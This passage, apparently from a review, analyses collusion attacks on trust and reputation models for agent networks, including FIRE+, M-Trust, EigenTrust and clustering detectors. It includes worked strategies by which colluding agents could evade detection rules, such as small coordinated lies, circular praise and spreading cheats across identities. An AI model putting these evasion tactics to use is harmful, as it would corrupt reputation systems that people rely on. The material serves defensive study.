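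The memory is still an improvement on the filters described earlier, which judge each batch of reports afresh. One unusual report lowers confidence in an honest witness but need not exclude it. However, the pseudo-code keeps no list of the agents it deletes. The rule also ignores recommenders that are not in the history, so a deleted colluder is treated as unknown again, and accomplices could recommend it back in.

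### Policies for connecting and asking

FIRE+ specifies policies for how agents act on trust scores. An agent with the "limited cooperation" policy works with a partner until the partner becomes untrustworthy, then disconnects. Under the "conservative" connection policy, an agent connects to a recommender only if the recommender is already in its history with a confidence above zero. A "greedy" agent connects to whichever agent supplies the most recommendations, regardless of that agent's trust or confidence.

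Other policies cover referrals, in which the evaluator asks its direct neighbours about a target and adds the target to its history if the replies show it to be trustworthy. If the result is "not yet known", the evaluator puts the target back in a queue and asks the target's own neighbours, who are the agents most likely to know the target and to be its accomplices.

### A small network by hand

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the publisher's agent is considering a transcription service whose work deserves a rating of −0.5. It asks about the service at three scanning firms, B, C and D, which have all been good partners and have direct trust scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. B and D answer honestly with −0.4 and −0.6, but C is colluding with the service and answers +0.9. The thresholds are λ = 0.6 and μ = −0.2.

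With direct trust, the weights are 0.875 for B, 1 for C and 0.625 for D, and the reputation is

(0.875 × −0.4 + 1 × 0.9 + 0.625 × −0.6) / 2.5 = +0.07

C has the most influence because it sells the best scans.

Now suppose the evaluator also remembers how accurate each firm has been as a witness. B has given five accurate reports, D has given two, and C has been caught in one lie. With steps of 0.1, their witness trust is 0.41, 0.19 and −0.10, which gives weights of 0.76 for B, 0.49 for D and 0.125 for C. The reputation falls to −0.35, fairly close to the truth. After two more exposed lies, C would have no weight, however good its scans were.

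The table shows the results of applying the collusion rule with the three tolerances that Qureshi tested. It also includes two harder cases in which the evaluator has no record of anyone as a witness, so all three firms have equal weight. In the last row, D has joined the conspiracy and also reports +0.9.

| Case | Witness reputation | Gap for B | Gap for C | Gap for D | Lose confidence at δ = 0.2 | At δ = 0.4 | At δ = 0.8 |
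|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C lies, witness records exist | −0.35 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.25 | C, D | C | C |
| C lies, no witness records | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.57 | B, C, D | C, D | C |
| C and D lie, no witness records | +0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.43 | B, C, D | B, C, D | B |

The strictest tolerance always penalises at least one honest firm, because the rule measures distance from an average that the lie has shifted. When C lies and there are no records, the average falls between the honest ratings and the false one, far from all of them. A loose tolerance avoids this, but when the liars are in the majority it penalises only the honest firm.

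Witness-witness collusion is harder to detect. If B, C and D all repeat a rating of +0.9 that two distant colluding firms invented, every gap is zero and nobody loses confidence. The evaluator discovers that the rating is false only by hiring the service. Unless it then traces the rating back to the colluding firms, it will blame B, C and D, which only passed the rating on.

### The simulations

Qureshi tested the model with 200 agents in a modified version of Madhoc, a simulator for mobile networks. Four-fifths of the agents were not malicious:

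| Agent type | Number | As a partner | As a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | Always cooperates | Tells the truth |
| Lying | 20 | Always cheats | Praises untrustworthy agents and runs down trustworthy ones |
| Misleading | 20 | Cooperates until the other agent becomes untrustworthy | Calls everyone trustworthy |
| Trust-aware | 150 | Same as misleading agents | Tells the truth |

The misleading agents come closest to enticers. Qureshi tested two types of trust-aware agents separately. TA1 agents used only direct trust and direct reputation. TA2 agents also used witness trust and witness reputation, and could follow a chain of referrals up to five agents long. Both types had the conservative connection policy, while the lying and misleading agents had the greedy one.

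Each history held 20 entries. Each of the 200 time steps had between 10 and 30 new transactions, or between 10 and 30 per agent over the whole run. The tests used only two of FIRE's four information sources, direct and witness information, on the grounds that collusion occurs there. This left out certified references, the source that colluders can corrupt most easily.

The clearest results concern the connections that trust-aware agents had with malicious ones:

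| | FIRE | FIRE+, δ = 0.2 | FIRE+, δ = 0.4 | FIRE+, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious connections per TA1 agent | 2.10 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Malicious connections per TA2 agent | 3.86 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

TA1 agents had 3.31 connections in total under FIRE and 2.89 under FIRE+. For TA2 agents the totals were 5.95 and 5.65. Qureshi gives a single FIRE+ total for each type without naming the tolerance. If the totals belong to δ = 0.2, then the malicious share fell from 63 to 5 per cent for TA1 agents and from 65 to 4 per cent for TA2 agents. (Qureshi's text gives 76 per cent for TA2 agents under FIRE, which does not fit his own table.)

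This is a large improvement, and agents did not achieve it by isolating themselves. On the same assumption, the average TA2 agent's connections with non-malicious agents rose from about 2.1 to about 5.4.

Qureshi goes further and concludes that FIRE+ misses collusion less than 1 per cent of the time. He appears to have read 0.22 malicious connections per agent as a percentage. About 4 per cent of connections were malicious, but even that figure doesn't measure how often FIRE+ detects collusion. To calculate a detection rate, he would have needed to count how many colluders each evaluator met and how many of them it identified.

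### More dropped connections, or fewer?

The figures for dropped connections are harder to interpret. With δ = 0.2, TA1 agents using FIRE+ had dropped an average of 9.98 connections by the end, more than agents using FIRE. Qureshi counts this as a success because the agents were getting rid of risky neighbours. TA2 agents using FIRE+ dropped only 3.64, and he counts this as a success too because they had met fewer risky neighbours.

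A high number of dropped connections may mean that an agent is good at removing cheats or bad at keeping them out, and it may also include honest neighbours dropped by mistake. TA2 agents dropped about as many connections under FIRE as under FIRE+, yet they had nearly eighteen times as many malicious connections under FIRE, so counting malicious connections is the better test.

That count also raises doubts about which part of FIRE+ causes the improvement. TA1 agents had no separate witness trust, but under FIRE+ they had slightly fewer malicious connections than TA2 agents. As a share of all connections, the difference between 5 and 4 per cent is small. TA2 agents had about twice as many connections, but this was also true under FIRE. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the collusion rule and the connection policy, and little from separating witness trust from direct trust.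 Qureshi nevertheless calls multi-dimensionality "a crucial factor" in resisting these attacks. To support this, he would have needed to run TA1 and TA2 agents with the same information and the same rule, changing only the score that weights the witnesses.

### A weak opponent

The version of FIRE in these tests appears to be the basic one, which assumes that witnesses are honest. Qureshi describes FIRE's four components and its referral process but never mentions its credibility extension, and he states that the baseline had no protection against collusion. The extension would have reduced the influence of any witness whose praise led to a bad job, though it would not have stopped every liar. Comparing FIRE+ with plain FIRE therefore shows that some defence is better than none, but not whether FIRE+ is better than the defence FIRE's designers had already built.

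The conservative policy causes a similar problem because it depends on the confidence value, which plain FIRE does not have. The FIRE agents therefore either used another policy or could not apply this one fully. The results reflect both a new trust model and a stricter rule for choosing neighbours.

The baseline, FIRE, also performed badly. Malicious agents made up 20 per cent of the population but about 64 per cent of the connections of agents using FIRE, roughly three times what random pairing would produce. This is probably because the malicious agents accepted connections freely while the others were careful. If so, simply limiting connections from unfamiliar agents that connect readily might have helped a great deal without analysing witnesses at all, but Qureshi did not test this.

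His starting conditions may also have made the task easier. Initial trust ratings came from normal distributions with means of 0.75 for honest agents, 0.25 for trust-aware ones and −0.5 for malicious ones. He does not make clear whether the agents gave or received these ratings. If they received them, the evaluators already distrusted most of the cheats when the simulation began.

### Honest agents under suspicion

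Qureshi did not count false positives. Connections with agents that were not malicious rose, which is reassuring because such a rise would be unlikely if the model regularly expelled honest agents. But the total number of these connections does not show how many honest witnesses lost their influence or had to be replaced.

However, trust-aware agents of the TA2 type had an average witness trust of 0.9 under FIRE but only 0.1 under FIRE+ with δ = 0.2. The averages for the ten honest agents were the same, though the FIRE+ figure rose to 0.6 when δ was 0.8. Qureshi treats the low values as healthy caution about malicious agents, but some of the caution was probably directed at honest agents. Nearly all of the TA2 agents' connections under FIRE+ were with agents that were not malicious, and 0.1 is below the 0.25 at which trust-aware agents started. This can't be confirmed from the averages, because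 they may include ratings of cheats that the agents remembered but no longer dealt with.

The hand-worked network suggests that a tolerance of 0.2, which gave the best protection in the simulations, also penalises honest witnesses whose ratings differ moderately from the average. How often this happens would depend on how much honest experience varies. If a transcription service does well on typed pages and badly on handwriting, for example, its customers could disagree by more than 0.2 without anyone lying. Reporting how many honest and malicious agents were deleted at each tolerance would have shown the trade-off directly.

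### Colluders that do not adapt

The lying and misleading agents followed fixed policies and had no particular partners to protect. A misleading agent praised everyone, and a lying agent praised any agent that was untrustworthy. The lying agents therefore helped each other, but no group in the simulations picked a single target and coordinated its testimony. An appendix to the thesis repeats the comparison with 30 per cent malicious agents, again with fixed behaviour.

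A group that knew the rule could better avoid detection, most easily by telling small lies. If δ is 0.2 and a colluder stays within 0.2 of the weighted average, the confidence placed in it never falls, and under the pseudo-code it rises with each report. Several colluders can shift the average together, then follow it.

Colluding witnesses can also build up confidence. Qureshi does not give the actual amounts, but suppose that each report within the tolerance adds one unit of confidence and each report outside it removes one. A witness that agreed with the majority twice for every lie would gain one unit per cycle and never be deleted. It would not even need experience of the services it was rating if it could guess what others would report. A colluder gives up little by agreeing with the majority, particularly about a target it does not care about.

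Tracking trust in witnesses separately would partly limit this strategy, because the evaluator also lowers its trust in a witness whose recommendation leads to a bad job. But agents can exploit that check by alternating between honesty and lies, much as con-man agents exploit direct trust.

### No sign of a replication

The conference paper, the thesis and the journal article come from the same researchers and present the same model. Qureshi and colleagues say in the journal article's abstract that "extensive simulation experiments" verify the model's credibility, but they ran those experiments themselves, and no other group appears to have published a replication. The tables in the thesis give one average for each setting and don't show how much the results varied between runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the small differences between TA1 and TA2 agents are meaningful.

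The thesis doesn't fully specify several details needed to repeat its experiments, including how trust is updated for agents with no good interactions, how much confidence changes, and whether agreement raises confidence at all, so two careful programmers could build different models from it. The witness-based attack has somewhat stronger support, because two groups reported simulations in which agents that trusted their partners' recommendations were exposed to more cheats.

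### M-Trust

Qureshi, Min and Kouvatsos also developed M-Trust, a lighter scheme for the same kind of mobile network. They described it in a conference paper, *M-Trust* (2010), and a journal article, *A distributed reputation and trust management scheme for mobile peer-to-peer networks* (2012). The thesis covers it in the chapter after FIRE+. M-Trust keeps FIRE+'s distinction between direct and witness information, its weighted average of ratings, and its confidence value for each agent. It leaves out separate witness trust and the collusion rule because its main aim is to collect ratings quickly without filling a phone's memory.

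An M-Trust agent adopts a direct neighbour's rating of the target if that neighbour's trust score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it asks other neighbours that it trusts more. For recommendations from further away, it takes a weighted average and multiplies the result by its confidence, which starts at 0.5 for a target it has never met.

In one of Qureshi's examples, node B trusts its neighbour A at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. A rates node C at 0.8, so B replaces its own rating of C with 0.8. If A were an enticer and C its accomplice, that one report would be enough to make B trust C. M-Trust therefore assumes that a good partner is an honest witness, which is the assumption FIRE+ was designed to remove.

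The tests of M-Trust do not show the drawbacks of this. With 200 moving agents, the scheme identified 99 per cent of malicious agents when they made up 15 per cent of the network, and 96 per cent when they made up 30 per cent. With faster movement and the larger malicious share, it identified 93 per cent. But malicious agents began with an average trust of 0.15 and honest ones with 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of them were easy to tell apart from the start. Qureshi describes no enticers in these tests and gives no false positive rate.

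## Simulated tests of methods that search the whole rating network

An evaluator using FIRE or FIRE+ has only the reports it receives. If three colluders praise a transcription service, the publisher's agent receives three good reports but cannot check whether the reporters also praise each other. A market operator that stored every rating could check this, and might find that the service and its three supporters all give each other top marks while everyone else rates them poorly.

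Several methods search the full set of ratings for patterns like this. They need someone to collect the ratings, which is awkward in an open system where independent owners have no duty to report to a central authority. They must also use shortcuts, because finding every tightly connected group in a large network is computationally hard. Many researchers build on EigenTrust or compare their methods with it, although it does not look for colluders.

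### EigenTrust

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 to help users of file-sharing networks avoid fake files. It gives every agent a single score, which is that agent's share of all the trust in the network. Niknafs, Dorri Nogoorani and Jalili (2015), in *A Collusion Mitigation Scheme for Reputation Systems*, set out the calculation. It begins with s_ij, the number of satisfactory dealings agent i has had with agent j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Agent i's local rating of j is

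c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Each agent's ratings therefore add up to 1, and a liar gains no extra influence by claiming thousands of successful dealings. The formula also changes negative balances to zero, so an agent that has cheated a customer ten times gets the same rating from that customer as a stranger does.

EigenTrust then weights each agent's ratings by the agent's own score. Since the scores depend on each other, it starts from an initial guess and repeats this calculation until they settle:

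t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of scores and C′ is the transpose of the matrix of local ratings, so C′t adds up the trust that each agent receives from the others. The list p divides a fixed share of trust, a, among pre-trusted agents that the operator has chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Eigentrust in Computing the Reputation of Social Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) gives the first few members of a network as an example of pre-trusted agents.

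An example network has two honest agents and two colluders, with a = 0.1 and both honest agents equally pre-trusted. The first honest agent gives 0.9 of its trust to the second and 0.1 to a colluder that once did a good job for it. The second gives all its trust to the first. The colluders rate only each other.

| | First honest agent | Second honest agent | First colluder | Second colluder | Colluders' total |
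|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Round 2 | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| Round 3 | 0.460 | 0.422 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.118 |
| Final scores | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.166 | 0.149 | 0.315 |

The colluders end with about 32 per cent of all trust, although only one honest agent trusts either of them, and only slightly. In every round, they receive 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, of the first honest agent's score. They pass none of it back, so they lose only the 10 per cent of their total that the formula returns to the pre-trusted agents. Their total grows until the gain equals the loss. With the first honest agent's score at 0.351, that total is 0.09 × 0.351 / 0.1, or about 0.32.

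Most of this comes from their ratings of each other. If the first colluder instead divided its trust equally between the two honest agents, it would end with about 4 per cent and its accomplice with nothing.

Increasing *a* reduces the colluders' share of the trust, to 17 per cent at *a* = 0.2 and 5 per cent at *a* = 0.5. With no pre-trusted agents, they would eventually hold all of it. But a larger *a* also makes the scores depend more on the operator's choice of pre-trusted agents and less on agents' experience.

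EigenTrust also uses one score for both an agent's work and its ratings of others, which is the weakness FIRE+ was meant to fix.

### Finding agents that rate alike

Niknafs and her co-authors wanted to identify the ring and ignore its ratings. Their Colluders Similarity Measure compares how two agents, v and w, have rated the partners they share:

CSM(v, w) = 1 − √(Σ_x (b_vx − b_wx)² / n)

where b_vx is v's positive ratings of x minus its negative ones, divided by the number of dealings, and n is the number of shared partners. The result is 1 if the two agents agree completely and −1 if they disagree completely.

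Colluders agree because they praise the same accomplices and run down the same outsiders. However, honest agents often agree as well. Suppose two colluders give an accomplice +1 and a good service −1, which makes their similarity 1. Two honest customers who give the accomplice −0.6 and −0.8, and the good service +0.8 and +0.6, have a similarity of 0.8. The method therefore needs other evidence, which it collects in these steps:

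1. Ordinary agents act as "trust managers" and keep records on other agents. They report any pair in which one agent rates the other unusually often.
2. A central component calculates the similarity of every pair of suspects.
3. It takes the most similar pair and forms a cluster from all the other suspects that resemble both of them closely enough.
4. It removes a member from the cluster if another member has complained about it more than a set number of times.
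5. It repeats the last two steps for the next most similar pair, and so on, then blacklists every agent still in a cluster. The reputation model ignores a blacklisted agent's ratings.

The third step never adds the starting pair to its own cluster. In a ring of three, each member joins when the other two are the starting pair, but a ring of two goes undetected unless a third suspect rates as they do. Members of a larger ring could try to avoid detection by rating each other less often or by making a few complaints about each other. Colluders might also become trust managers and fail to report their accomplices, which the simulations did not test.

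Niknafs and colleagues simulated networks of 50, 125 and 200 agents in which 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the agents colluded. They averaged the results over 25 runs of 600 rounds each. The colluders always praised each other, always complained about everyone else and gave good service 20 per cent of the time. Honest agents failed less than 10 per cent of the time.

Adding the blacklist to EigenTrust lowered the colluders' average reputation and raised the honest agents' average. With 50 agents and 10 per cent colluders, the average for pre-trusted agents rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The blacklist had a similar effect on PeerTrust, a model that gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble the evaluator's.

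These averages show resistance to collusion, but they don't show how many colluders the method detected or whether it blacklisted honest agents. A blacklisted agent loses its influence as a rater, but other agents can still rate it, so an honest agent on the blacklist could keep a high reputation. Niknafs and her co-authors accept that no one can claim to detect colluders accurately, and suggest reducing the weight of a suspect's ratings according to the strength of the evidence.

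The paper's description of PeerTrust also differs from its printed formula. In the description, the blacklist removes a colluder's rating from both the total and the divisor, but the formula removes it only from the total. Code that followed the formula would count each ignored rating as a zero and lower the reputation of anyone a colluder had rated.

### Looking for mutual praise

Researchers in southern Italy developed another series of methods from 2022 onwards. The first, Marcianò's *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, starts with a table of every agent's trust in every other agent. It classifies two agents as colluders if they give each other high ratings, those ratings are similar, and other agents place little trust in them. Without the last condition, good agents that rate each other highly would look like colluders.

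Marcianò illustrates the method with twelve agents, including two pairs of colluders. Setting aside the high mutual ratings leaves the colluders with trust values between 0.022 and 0.025, and the least trusted honest agent with 0.199. Any cut-off between 0.025 and 0.199 therefore separates the four colluders from the honest agents. Marcianò chose the thresholds by hand and did not test them on other networks.

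The 2024 version by Cotronei and colleagues calculates its thresholds from the ratings:

1. It finds each agent's highest rating of anyone else and takes the lowest of these as the threshold for a high rating.
2. It removes every rating at or above the threshold.
3. It adds up the trust that each agent still receives and classifies those with little left as malicious.
4. It reduces the malicious agents' ratings of each other almost to zero and recalculates everyone's reputation.

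Their example has fourteen agents, including three colluders. Working through the ratings they print gives these totals after the second step:

| Agents | Trust remaining |
|---|---|
| 3 colluders | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| 3 honest agents with high ratings | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| 4 honest agents with moderate ratings | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| 4 honest agents with low ratings | 0.07 to 0.12 |

One honest agent has 0.067 left and one colluder has 0.074, so no cut-off could separate the two groups on this figure alone. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.96, which would classify all fourteen agents as malicious. A cut-off of 0.29, the average for the six agents that received any high rating, would catch the three colluders but also the four honest agents that had low ratings. The method would have to apply the 0.29 cut-off only to those six agents to catch just the colluders, as the paper reports. The pseudo-code also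 reverses the test, putting agents above the cut-off on the malicious list.

The method also assumes that every agent has rated every other agent. In a network of 25,000 agents, that would take almost 625 million ratings. Real customers deal with only a few providers, and the method treats a missing rating as complete distrust. The four small publishers that hire each other's staff would risk being flagged as colluders, since they praise each other and have few outside customers. Cotronei and her co-authors acknowledge that their method would perform worse on sparse networks.

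The final step gives colluders another way to exploit the method. Each agent's ratings must still add up to 1, so reducing a colluder's ratings of its known accomplices increases all its other ratings. In the fourteen-agent example, one colluder's rating of an honest agent rises from 0.06 to 0.50. A ring could keep one member out of the mutual praise and give it small ratings, which the correction would then enlarge. The gain would be limited because the colluders' own scores also fall, but a blacklist like the one Niknafs and her co-authors used would prevent it.

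### An error a thousand times smaller

Cotronei and her co-authors claim that their 2024 method produces an error about a thousand times lower than EigenTrust's in medium-sized networks. They do not define error as missing colluders or wrongly accusing honest agents.

They first delete all the agents their method has classified as malicious and calculate the reputations of those that remain. These are the "ideal" reputations. They then run each method on the full network, take the scores of the same remaining agents, and measure how far they are from the ideal ones, as a proportion of the ideal scores' overall size. The table shows some of their results, with the ratios added:

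| Agents | Malicious share | EigenTrust's error | New method's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.048 | 0.00042 | 114 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.064 | 0.0023 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.015 | 0.000013 | 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.000073 | 270 |
| 25,000 | 10% | 0.0038 | 0.00000011 | 35,000 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 0.0051 | 0.00000058 | 8,800 |

"A thousand times" is therefore about right for 1,000 agents with few colluders, but the ratio increases greatly with network size.

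The new method does well on this measure largely because it leaves honest agents' ratings of each other unchanged and almost eliminates the ratings within the ring, so its result is bound to be close to a calculation without the ring. EigenTrust, by design, adds trust for pre-trusted agents, which moves the scores away from the ideal ones. The experimenters also set EigenTrust to pre-trust everyone not classified as malicious, although it normally relies on a few carefully chosen agents.

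The error doesn't depend on whether the classification is correct, because both methods and the calculation of the ideal reputations use the same list of malicious agents. Suppose the list for the four-agent network named the two honest agents instead of the two colluders. The new method would reduce the first honest agent's rating of the second almost to zero, so nearly all of the first agent's trust would go to the colluder it rates. All the trust in the network would end up with the colluders, half each. The ideal reputations, calculated for the colluders alone, would also be half each, so the error would be zero.

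In these experiments, Cotronei and her co-authors were trying to correct a side effect of EigenTrust, which makes honest agents' scores more alike than their ratings justify. They say they were not trying to improve detection. The results support their claim to have corrected the side effect, provided that the list of colluders is right.

### Several rings at once

Marcianò explains in his doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2024), that this method treats all colluders as a single group. If there are several rings, each distorts the reputations that the method uses to find the others. In *A Strategy to Detect Colluding Groups by Reputation Measures* (2023), Marcianò, Rosaci and Sarnè had already proposed sorting agents into clusters first. They found that looking for the cluster with the worst reputation worked for one ring but missed any others, so they added a threshold and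 repeated the search.

In 2025, Cotronei and colleagues published a fuller account of this approach. It begins by calculating the similarity of each pair of agents from their ratings of each other, a_ij and a_ji:

similarity = (a_ij + a_ji) / (2 × (0.1 + |a_ij − a_ji|))

Two agents that rate each other 0.9 have a similarity of 9, and two that rate each other 0.4 have a similarity of 4. If one gives 0.9 and gets nothing back, the result is only 0.45. The method then continues as follows:

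1. Spectral clustering, a standard technique that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities, places each agent at a point in space. Agents with strong connections end up close together.
2. A second standard technique, k-means, divides the points into a chosen number of clusters.
3. The method calculates the average reputation of each cluster and removes those at or below a threshold.
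4. It recalculates the reputations of the remaining agents and repeats the third step until every cluster is above the threshold.

The repetition matters when one ring supports another. In an example with eight agents, the method finds four pairs with average reputations of 0.20, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06. One pair at 0.12 is honest and the other is colluding. With a threshold of 0.11, the method first removes the pair at 0.06, which had been giving the other colluding pair ratings of 0.95. Without those ratings, the second colluding pair drops to 0.10, so the method removes it too, while the honest pair rises to 0.14.

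The threshold must be chosen precisely. At 0.13, the method would have removed the honest pair in the first round, and at 0.05 it would have removed nobody. The network's administrator sets the threshold, and Cotronei and her co-authors recognise that the choice is arbitrary. They chose the number of clusters by trying different values and keeping the one that gave the best results. They could do this because they knew which simulated agents were colluding. An administrator would not know this, and so could not tell which value was best.

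### How many of the accused are honest?

The 2025 tests did count false positives, and measured both precision, the proportion of accused agents that are colluders, and recall, the proportion of colluders caught. In a network of 10,000 agents, a quarter of them colluders, precision was 97 per cent for clustering and 77 per cent for the 2024 method. As the share of colluders varied, the precision of clustering stayed between 89 and 98 per cent, while that of the 2024 method ranged from 15 to 77 per cent and was lowest when there were few colluders. Cotronei and colleagues describe the recall of clustering as very high.

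They attribute the older method's low precision to the fact that it also accuses honest agents with low ratings, as in the fourteen-agent example. Clustering was slower, taking about 1,700 seconds for 10,000 agents, while the older method took just over 100.

The published tests measured very different things:

| Method | Agents | Colluders | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
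| Similarity measure, Niknafs and colleagues | 50 to 200 | 10 to 40% | Not reported | Not reported |
| First mutual-praise method, Marcianò | 12, one example | 4 agents | All 4 | None |
| 2024 method, Cotronei and colleagues | 50 to 25,000 | 10 to 50% | Not reported in 2024 | Not reported in 2024 |
| Clustering, Cotronei and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | Up to 25% | "Very high" recall | 3% of accused agents at 10,000 agents and 25% colluders |

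Precision can make a detector look safer than it would be in practice, because precision depends on how common colluders are. If both methods caught all 2,500 colluders in the 10,000-agent test, clustering wrongly accused about 77 of the 7,500 honest agents, or 1 per cent, and the older method about 750, or 10 per cent.

If only 100 of the 10,000 agents were colluders and each method accused honest agents at the same rate as before, clustering would accuse the 100 colluders and about 100 honest agents. About half of the accused would then be innocent, compared with about nine in ten under the older method. These figures are illustrative, since the rate could change with the share of colluders, but an operator that planned to expel every accused agent would need to know the rate.

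Cotronei and her co-authors compared clustering only with their own earlier method, and state that they know of no other algorithm designed for several rings. But the 2023 paper by Marcianò and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, cites two earlier systems that deal with multiple groups. The method Niknafs and her co-authors published in 2015 also forms more than one cluster. Nobody appears to have run these methods on the same simulated networks.

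### The experimenter chooses the colluders' strategy

Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen reported in 2009 that simulated cheats could defeat several trust models designed for marketplaces. In 2012 they proposed a method for detecting groups of cheats, which Niknafs and colleagues summarise. The method divides agents into clusters with k-means, then checks whether the members of each cluster help each other and harm outsiders more than those of a normal cluster do. The check for harm could help the four small publishers avoid being flagged as cheats, because their mutual praise doesn't harm anyone else.

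Kerr and Cohen's result shows how much test results depend on the choice of cheats. In the tests of whole-network methods, the colluders mostly behave in the way the detection rule is designed to catch. In the similarity experiments, they lie about every agent, which makes their ratings almost identical. In the Italian group's worked examples, they rate each other very highly and have almost no support from outsiders, which matches the group's definition of collusion. The papers give few details of how the colluders in the larger simulations assigned their ratings.

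Three colluders who knew the rule could arrange their praise in a circle, with A rating only B, B rating only C, and C rating only A. If they replaced the pair in the four-agent network, they would still collect 32 per cent of the trust under EigenTrust, because the only trust that leaves the ring is the share that returns to the pre-trusted agents. Since no two of them praise each other, Marcianò's first method would count their praise as outside support and clear all three. In the clustering method, a one-way rating of 0.9 produces a similarity of 0.45, a twentieth of what mutual praise would produce.

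Some methods would still work against the circle. The 2024 version removes high ratings whether or not they are mutual, and the similarity measure might catch the three colluders if they all complained about the same outsiders. They could avoid that by rating outsiders honestly, but then they could not bad-mouth them. A sacrificial witness is even harder to detect, because honest customers rate it highly and its accomplice does not need to praise it in return.

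Cotronei and her co-authors acknowledge that simulations alone cannot find the worst attack. Simulations also cannot show which strategies real colluders use or how many colluders to expect, because the experimenter decides both. The test of TAUCA on a competition platform avoided part of this problem because people outside the research team chose the attacks.

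## What has been proved about resistance to manipulation

Few proofs about trust and reputation models address collusion. Most concern a single cheating agent, one party with many fake identities, or an agent that abandons an identity with a bad reputation, so their relevance to collusion depends on how far they extend to groups.

### Rebuilding trust between cheats

Salehi-Abari and White simulated con-man agents, which cheat each time they have rebuilt trust, but the simulations did not establish whether the attack worked only with particular settings. Their paper *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* answered that question with algebra.

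Their simplest case is the estimate used by the Beta Reputation System:

T = (successes + 1) / (all dealings + 2)

Suppose the transcription service cheats the publisher whenever its score reaches 0.8.

| Stage | Successes | All dealings | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 good jobs | 3 | 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| First cheat | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 4 more good jobs | 7 | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Second cheat | 7 | 9 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
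| 4 more good jobs | 11 | 13 | 12/15 = 0.80 |

Each cycle of four good jobs and one cheat adds 4 to the numerator of the score and 5 to the denominator, so the score always returns to 0.8 and the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely. For any threshold T_c, the agent must do T_c/(1 − T_c) good jobs per cheat.

The estimate is accurate, since the service does succeed in four jobs out of five. An honest but careless service could have the same record. The con-man, however, chooses which jobs to spoil, so it can do good work on four jobs worth 2 credits each and then cheat on one worth 500. Weighting each job by its value would reduce this advantage, but the analysis counts all jobs equally.

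The proof also assumes that the publisher keeps hiring the service after a cheat, when its score is only 0.67. A publisher that refused any service scoring below 0.8 would stop this con-man. But a con-man that starts with eight good jobs and does nine more after each cheat gets back to 0.9 every time and never drops below 0.8.

### The theorems for FIRE and other models

Salehi-Abari and White proved similar results for the direct trust component of three other models. These models use a scale from −1 to +1, where a threshold of 0.8 is stricter because an agent has to succeed nine times in ten to average 0.8.

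| Model | Good deals needed after each cheat | With a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-type models | T_c/(1 − T_c) | 4 |
| ReGreT | Fewer than (1 + T_c)/(1 − T_c) | 9 always suffice |
| FIRE | λ ln[(2e^(1/λ) − 1 − T_c)/(1 − T_c)] − 1 | 6 at the default λ |
| Yu and Singh | ln(1 − β)/ln(1 − α) | 1 if α = β = 0.1; 7 if β = 0.5 |

In Yu and Singh's model, α sets how much an agent's reputation rises after a good transaction, and β sets how much it falls after a bad one. The formula for recovery after cheating does not include the threshold, so a con-man with a high reputation recovers as easily as one with a modest reputation.

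In FIRE, λ controls how fast old ratings lose weight. The calculation assumes that the evaluator keeps every rating, but by default FIRE keeps only ten. If the calculation is repeated with ten ratings, the con-man needs only four or five good deals between cheats, because the evaluator discards older ratings completely.

The paper is inconsistent about how serious FIRE's weakness is. It defines a vulnerability as medium-level if it exists under any settings but an attacker must know them to exploit it, and as high-level if the attacker does not need to know them. The introduction puts FIRE at the high level, but the list of hypotheses and the theorem put it at the medium level. The proof gives limited support to the medium rating, because the exact number of good deals depends on λ.

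However, an attacker does not need the exact number. Suppose it does nine good deals after every cheat, so that its record divides into blocks of ten that each begin with a cheat. FIRE gives older ratings less weight, so the cheat has at most a tenth of the weight in its block. The block's average is then at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and so is the average over all the blocks. This is true for every λ, so FIRE belongs at the high level by the paper's own definition.

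### Making each cheat cost more

Salehi-Abari and White designed a model, AER, to stop this attack. It uses Yu and Singh's formulas, but each cheat makes trust slower to earn and quicker to lose. The step up after a good deal shrinks to α(1 − β), and the step down after a cheat grows to β + γ(1 − β), where γ sets the speed of the change. They proved that the number of good deals needed to recover rises with every cheat and has no upper limit.

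With α, β and γ all starting at 0.1, the numbers rise quickly:

| Cheat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deals needed to recover | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 31 | 68 | 3,808 |

Under AER, an agent can always recover from a failure eventually, but the steps never return to their original sizes. An honest service that makes ten mistakes over a long period would therefore also need thousands of good jobs to recover from the last one. The proof assumes that every failure is deliberate cheating, so it guarantees nothing for honest agents that sometimes fail.

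A group can also divide the cheating among its members. One agent that reached 0.8, cheated ten times and recovered each time would need more than 5,700 good deals. Five agents that each cheated twice would need 16 good deals apiece to reach 0.8 and 8 more to recover, or 120 in all. AER's guarantee covers each identity separately, so both colluders and whitewashers can easily get around it.

### Earning credit honestly and spending it on a lie

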